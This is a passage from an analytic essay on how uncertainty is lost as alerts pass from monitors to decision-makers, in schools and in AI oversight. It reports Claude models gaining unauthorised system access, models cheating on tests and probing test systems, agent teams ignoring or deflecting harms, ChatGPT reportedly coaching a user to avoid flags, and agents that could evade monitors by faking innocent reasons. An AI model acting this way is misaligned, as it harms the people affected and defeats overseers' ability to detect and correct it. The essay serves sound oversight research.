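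Green's first flaw is too strong as a general claim. The German radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, and NORAD's staff caught every false warning that reached them in 1979 and 1980. But Green is right about the burden of proof, because neither example shows that a particular school's reviewers will catch an umbrella. Ordinary inspections won't show that either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. For example, an inspector can confirm that a stop button works without learning whether anyone would press it in time.

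### Testing people with false threats

Airports can test this during normal work. Their X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe the feedback in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. A message tells screeners whether they spotted the fictional item within a set time. If a screener reports a threat when the machine has inserted nothing, a message says that it was not a test, so the screener knows to treat the bag as a possible real threat.

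The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports now use the technique to measure how well screeners detect threats. Without it, a screener might work for years without seeing a bomb, and nobody would know whether that screener could recognise one. School gun detection has the same problem.

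In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some inserted items look artificial, which may undermine the method. Screeners might learn to spot the editing rather than the bomb, and their scores would then overstate how many real bombs they would find.

Threat image projection also tests only the screener. An audit of an alert chain has to follow the message to the person who would act:

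1. Send test alerts through the chain, each carrying a mark that stops anyone from mistaking it for a real one.
2. Log every handover, including the time, the sender, the recipient, the exact words and any evidence that somebody added.
3. Ask the last recipient how many of 100 such messages would turn out to be true.
4. Compare the answer with the first estimate, after adjusting that estimate for the added evidence.
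5. Record what each real alert turned out to be, and search for real events that triggered no alert or that someone wrongly dismissed.

Test clips need to be marked carefully, because Hawaii's false alert began as a drill and NORAD's 1979 alarm came from test data. Reviewers can work without knowing which clips are tests, as airport screeners do, if the software tells them as soon as they answer and blocks the clip from going further. Dispatchers and armed officers should know from the start that they are in an exercise. They will be calmer than in a real emergency, but the audit can still measure how the wording changes as the alert passes from dispatchers to officers.

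### A small invented audit

Suppose the school district takes 20 old alerts that reviewers had passed, nine of which showed a gun. On a scheduled morning, a reviewer sends them down the chain again, with "exercise" at the start and end of each message. Each person writes down their estimate of the chance of a gun before passing the message on. Nobody looks at a second camera or phones a witness, so the right estimate remains about 47%.

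| Person | Messages received that mention doubt | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Sees the picture | 50% |
| Security manager | 20 of 20 | 55% |
| Dispatcher | 17 of 20 | 60% |
| Officer | 6 of 20 | 90% |

The officers put the chance of a gun at 90%, but the evidence supports only 47%. Their odds are about ten times what they should be, although nobody has added any evidence. They should look at the boy's hands before drawing, because drawing at once is justified only if the chance of a gun is above 83%, but at 90% they would think they could skip the look.

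The log shows that most of the doubt disappears between the dispatcher and the officer. The reviewers did well, so giving them more training would waste money. The district instead adds fields for the source and the main doubt to the dispatch form and repeats the exercise with 20 other alerts. Now 16 of the 20 messages reach the officer with the doubt intact, and the officers' median estimate falls to 60%. The officers are still too sure, but they would look before acting. The increase from 6 messages to 16 is too large to be easily explained by luck, though the dispatchers' practice may account for part of it.

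The district also cancels ten of the first 20 alerts. Each cancellation goes to 15 people, and recipients acknowledge 138 of the 150 messages (92%) within two minutes. But the district finds that only three of the ten cancellations reached everybody.

To look for missed events, staff carry 20 inert guns past the cameras on a day when the pupils are away. The software flags 19, reviewers pass on 18 and the security manager forwards 17. The chain has missed three of the 20, but with so few tests the true miss rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Empty corridors probably make the guns easier to see, so the district should expect to miss more on a school day. It should also mix harmless objects into the test, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by passing everything on.

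## Overseeing more capable AI systems through alerts

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A company that runs them uses a monitor to scan the record of what each agent did and flag anything suspicious. Staff sort through the flags, managers read a summary, and a rating or report eventually reaches the board, a regulator or the public.

Suppose someone tells an agent to fix a program that keeps failing a test, and the agent deletes the test. The monitor scores this 0.71 for "sabotage". The agent may have been hiding its failure, or the test may have been out of date. The table shows where each of the five ways of losing doubt is most likely to affect a flag like this.

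| Handover | What people pass on | How doubt may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor to triage staff | A flag on one action | The flag leaves out the score |
| Staff to managers | A weekly summary, perhaps written by a language model | "May have hidden a failure" becomes "hid a failure" |
| Managers to the board | A risk rating | The rating loses its conditions, such as which agents the monitor covered |
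| Company to regulator or public | A report and an outside review of it | Readers count the review as a second source, though it used the company's own evidence |
| Any correction | A later finding that changes the count | It misses people who read the first version |

Most of what reaches the top of this chain is reassurance, whereas school alerts are alarms. A board usually hears "no serious incidents this quarter" rather than hearing about individual flags. The reliability of that statement depends on how much the monitor covers and how often it misses events. If the board isn't told this, it will be too sure that nothing is wrong.

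### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. During cybersecurity tests, the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

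Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first flagging 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

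Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI reviewer. However, the reviewer and the models under review were all versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots. The reviewer found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but one that misses nearly half of such incidents could still find all four by luck.

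A manager could fairly shorten the result to "we searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents". The board would also need to know that a model read the transcripts, and that the search looked for internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) kept this kind of caveat in its results on models that cheat in tests. It estimated how much cheating its monitor missed by checking the monitor against examples that people had found, and told readers to treat the results as lower bounds. In one case, a model given a task that had accidentally been made impossible ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt also set off a security alert, which gave staff evidence from outside the model's transcript.

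A monitor that isn't running sends no flags. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A manager who watched only the number of flags from the chats would have seen zero, which would have looked reassuring.

### When a language model writes the summary

Language models increasingly condense thousands of flags for managers. In the best-known test of how models handle qualifications, *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading journals. It checked whether each summary made a broader claim than the original by dropping the number or group a finding applied to ("parental warmth is protective"), changing a result from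 the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

The table gives some of their results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad claim.

| Model | Summaries with a broad claim, simple request | When asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
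| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of these models' summaries worse. A manager who adds "be accurate" to the instructions may therefore get a less careful summary and trust it more. Turning the randomness of the model's wording down to zero helped more. The odds of a broad claim were then 76% lower than at a common higher setting.

Human experts had summarised 100 of the medical articles for a journal that doctors read, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the originals. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. That figure is easy to misunderstand, because odds ratios sound larger than the differences in percentages behind them. Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 39 for LLaMA 3.3, though the share of its summaries with a broad claim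 was only four to five times the share of abstracts with one.

The test is also strict, since it counts "the drug reduces pain" as broader than "the drug reduced pain", and many readers would not be misled by the change of tense. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models that companies use in late 2026. Still, the differences between models matter for anyone choosing one. Summaries by all three Claude models and by GPT-3.5 were not significantly broader than the abstracts, so losing the qualifications is not inevitable.

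Small losses add up when one agent summarises another agent's summary. Of the 80 medical abstracts without a broad claim, about 86% still had none after Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised them, compared with about 44% for ChatGPT-4o. If each handover lost the same share of what remained, 64% would still have none after three handovers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 8% with ChatGPT-4o. These estimates are probably too low, since a qualification that survives the first summary may be hard to cut. A company can measure the loss in its own chain by sending old reports through it and counting the qualifications that remain.

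Models can also give their uncertainty as a number, sometimes very accurately. OpenAI reported in 2023 that on one set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. After the further training that turned the model into an assistant, the gap was about seven points. Few people could match even the seven-point gap without practice. But these results came from questions with known answers, and they don't show that "90% sure this was not sabotage" is equally reliable.

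A number's meaning can also change in a handover. If the first agent writes "70% confident" about its reading of a log, the second may report a 70% chance that an agent misbehaved. It is safer to have software copy the score, the source and the main doubt into the final report unchanged, and let the model write only the text around them. Software won't copy less accurately after thousands of flags, as a tired call-taker might.

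### A rating of "low" and the reasons behind it

Company reports on AI risk are the last handover and the only one outsiders can see. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The August rating covered models up to 15 July.

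Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from milder misalignment.

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public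 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk is low will stop applying as models become more capable, whereas good safeguards might keep working. Readers need to know that reason to judge how long they can rely on the rating, but summaries can easily repeat the word "low" without it. A board member who hears only "we rate the risk as low, and METR agrees" will reasonably expect the rating to hold for the next model.

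METR's agreement is also weaker corroboration than it sounds. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. They added their own judgement but no new evidence about the models. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is even less independent.

Anthropic warned that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, that their abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and that they might recognise tests more often than it thought. It also said the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating of "very low", so on its own reading it chose the more cautious word. The company could have vetoed METR's review or cut parts of it, but it did neither. After the company's feedback, METR made minor changes to the wording and improved some of its methodology,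 but kept its conclusions.

A hedge did disappear from the same report's discussion of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version described the increase only as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

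METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had now met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

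METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for its October review, including private company data, but readers saw less of the supporting evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the details might add to the acceleration METR was worried about. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows outsiders how much they are taking on trust, though it doesn't let them check the conclusions.

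Outside review can change what a company publishes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The claim had rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Agents that leave a problem to someone else

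An agent working in a team may be the first to notice that something is wrong. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent would act on what it noticed. They gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers designed the task so that no program could do both. Treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis and nobody else would already bring the average to about $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

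Teams generally accepted more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, programs built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points. A company could not have predicted either result from tests of a single agent.

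The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and so discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues took into account whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

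The San Francisco police likewise left the misread number plate to one another, and the remedies are similar. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Making one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, helped more, and it worked best when the manager also put the safety goals in writing. This is better evidence for giving each alert a single owner than one security director's experience in Charles County, though it comes from software agents rather than school staff.

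The study is limited because a Claude model labelled the transcripts, all the agents were Claude models, and the same behaviours explained the difference much less well in the news task. The single agent's choice is also only a reference point, since a hospital with a fixed budget might not always prefer the program that treats more people.

### Tumbler Ridge

The cases so far in this section mostly concern alerts about what an AI system did by itself. AI companies also scan what users write, and there the opposite error, dismissing a true alert, can lead to deaths.

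On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them students. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the shooter's account months earlier. The company has said that its systems and staff identified the account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence, and that it considered telling the police. It decided not to because the chats did not meet its test for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

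The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) summarizes a magazine investigation. According to the investigation, the banned account had discussed an attack on a famous real mall, and ChatGPT later advised the shooter, who was using a second account, to present violent scenarios as fiction to "never get flagged again." Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026) quotes the chatbot as saying, "Just be clever about it." The investigation did not describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) reported that the journalist behind the investigation was still waiting for answers from the company.

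At Kenwood, 15 people received an alert, and one passed it on after others had cancelled it. Here the alert never left the company. The ban may have made the matter look closed, but it did nothing about the person, who could open another account.

The company's test required an attack to be both likely ("credible") and soon ("imminent"). A vague plan for next year fails the second part however convincing it is, even though police would have more time to act on it. The test also set a high bar for every kind of referral. Someone who would accept 1,000 needless police enquiries to prevent one mass shooting should refer any user with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying one out.

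OpenAI had sensible reasons for caution, though. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many of them write violent fiction or say alarming things in distress. Suppose the company flagged 100,000 people a year and one of them would go on to attack. Referring them all to police would produce 99,999 mistaken reports, and an officer who heard only "planning a shooting" might arrive with a gun drawn. People in distress might also stop telling a chatbot, or anyone, what they were thinking. In June 2025, the staff had to decide without knowing what the public now knows about this user.

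OpenAI had options other than doing nothing or causing an armed visit. It could have sent the chats themselves to a specialist police unit, with a note that nobody had found a date or a weapon. Police could then have compared them with independent evidence that the company couldn't see, such as records of earlier calls to the same address, without visiting anyone. Nobody can say whether this would have prevented the attack.

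After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its test for referrals more flexible and would set up a direct contact with the national police. It also said it would have reported the account under the new rules. British Columbia is suing the company in California. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to warn police and never delivered the safety reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Its attorney general has also asked for a change to Canada's criminal law (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

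Any looser test will produce more referrals and could cause alarm fatigue among the police, so OpenAI and the police would need to record what each referral turned out to be.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The lessons from schools, hospitals and police forces depend on two conditions that may not hold for a very capable AI system. Alerts must be frequent enough and easy enough to check that people can learn how often they are true, and the system being monitored must not be able to influence the alerts.

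The first condition holds for ordinary misbehaviour such as cheating on tests, which agents do often enough for a company to count how many flags were right. It fails for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a base rate. A school that has never had a gun on its grounds has a milder version of this problem, because it can use figures from other schools.

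A long record without a catastrophe helps less than it seems to. If a company has seen none in n runs, and its monitor would catch a share s of them, the highest rate per run that is still plausible is roughly:

3 ÷ (n × s)

After a million runs, the formula gives an upper limit of three per million if the monitor catches everything and 30 per million if it catches a tenth. If nobody knows s, the share the monitor catches, the record sets no useful limit. The formula also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when the next model is more capable and has more access.

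The second condition is harder to meet because an agent, unlike a bag of crisps, can try to look harmless. If it knows about the monitor, it might avoid the actions that trigger an alert, or write an innocent reason for deleting the test, which a busy reviewer may accept. A day without alerts is then weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. If a monitor catches 95% of bad actions, a day without alerts cuts the odds that a bad action occurred to about a twentieth of what they were. If an agent can get 90% of bad actions past the monitor, the odds fall only to about nine-tenths of what they were.

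Armies have long faced opponents who deceive their sensors, but those opponents don't also review the sensor data and write the reports to headquarters. When a company uses one family of models for everything, the agent, the reviewer and the model that writes the summary may share the same faults.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how more capable systems could weaken oversight. If that happens, a monitor's error rate measured last year may be too low for this year's model. Any rate a company prints on an alert therefore needs a date and the name of the model it was measured on.

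The human part of the comparison holds up much better. A manager can drop the word "possible" from a report about an agent as easily as a dispatcher can from a report about a boy. Whatever the monitor is watching, a company can send marked test flags through its own staff and compare the board's estimate with the evidence. This audit can't measure how much a clever agent gets past the monitor. Staged misbehaviour might not either, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

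Acting on a doubtful alert often does less harm here, too. Pausing an agent for an hour usually wastes some computing time, while a mistaken police stop can get someone killed, so a company can reasonably pause agents on weak evidence. Pausing is more disruptive when the alert concerns a whole model that customers depend on, or one that the company is about to release. The managers weighing the evidence then have a reason to prefer the interpretation that lets them go ahead. The person who can order the pause should therefore see the original flag and have no stake in the release date.
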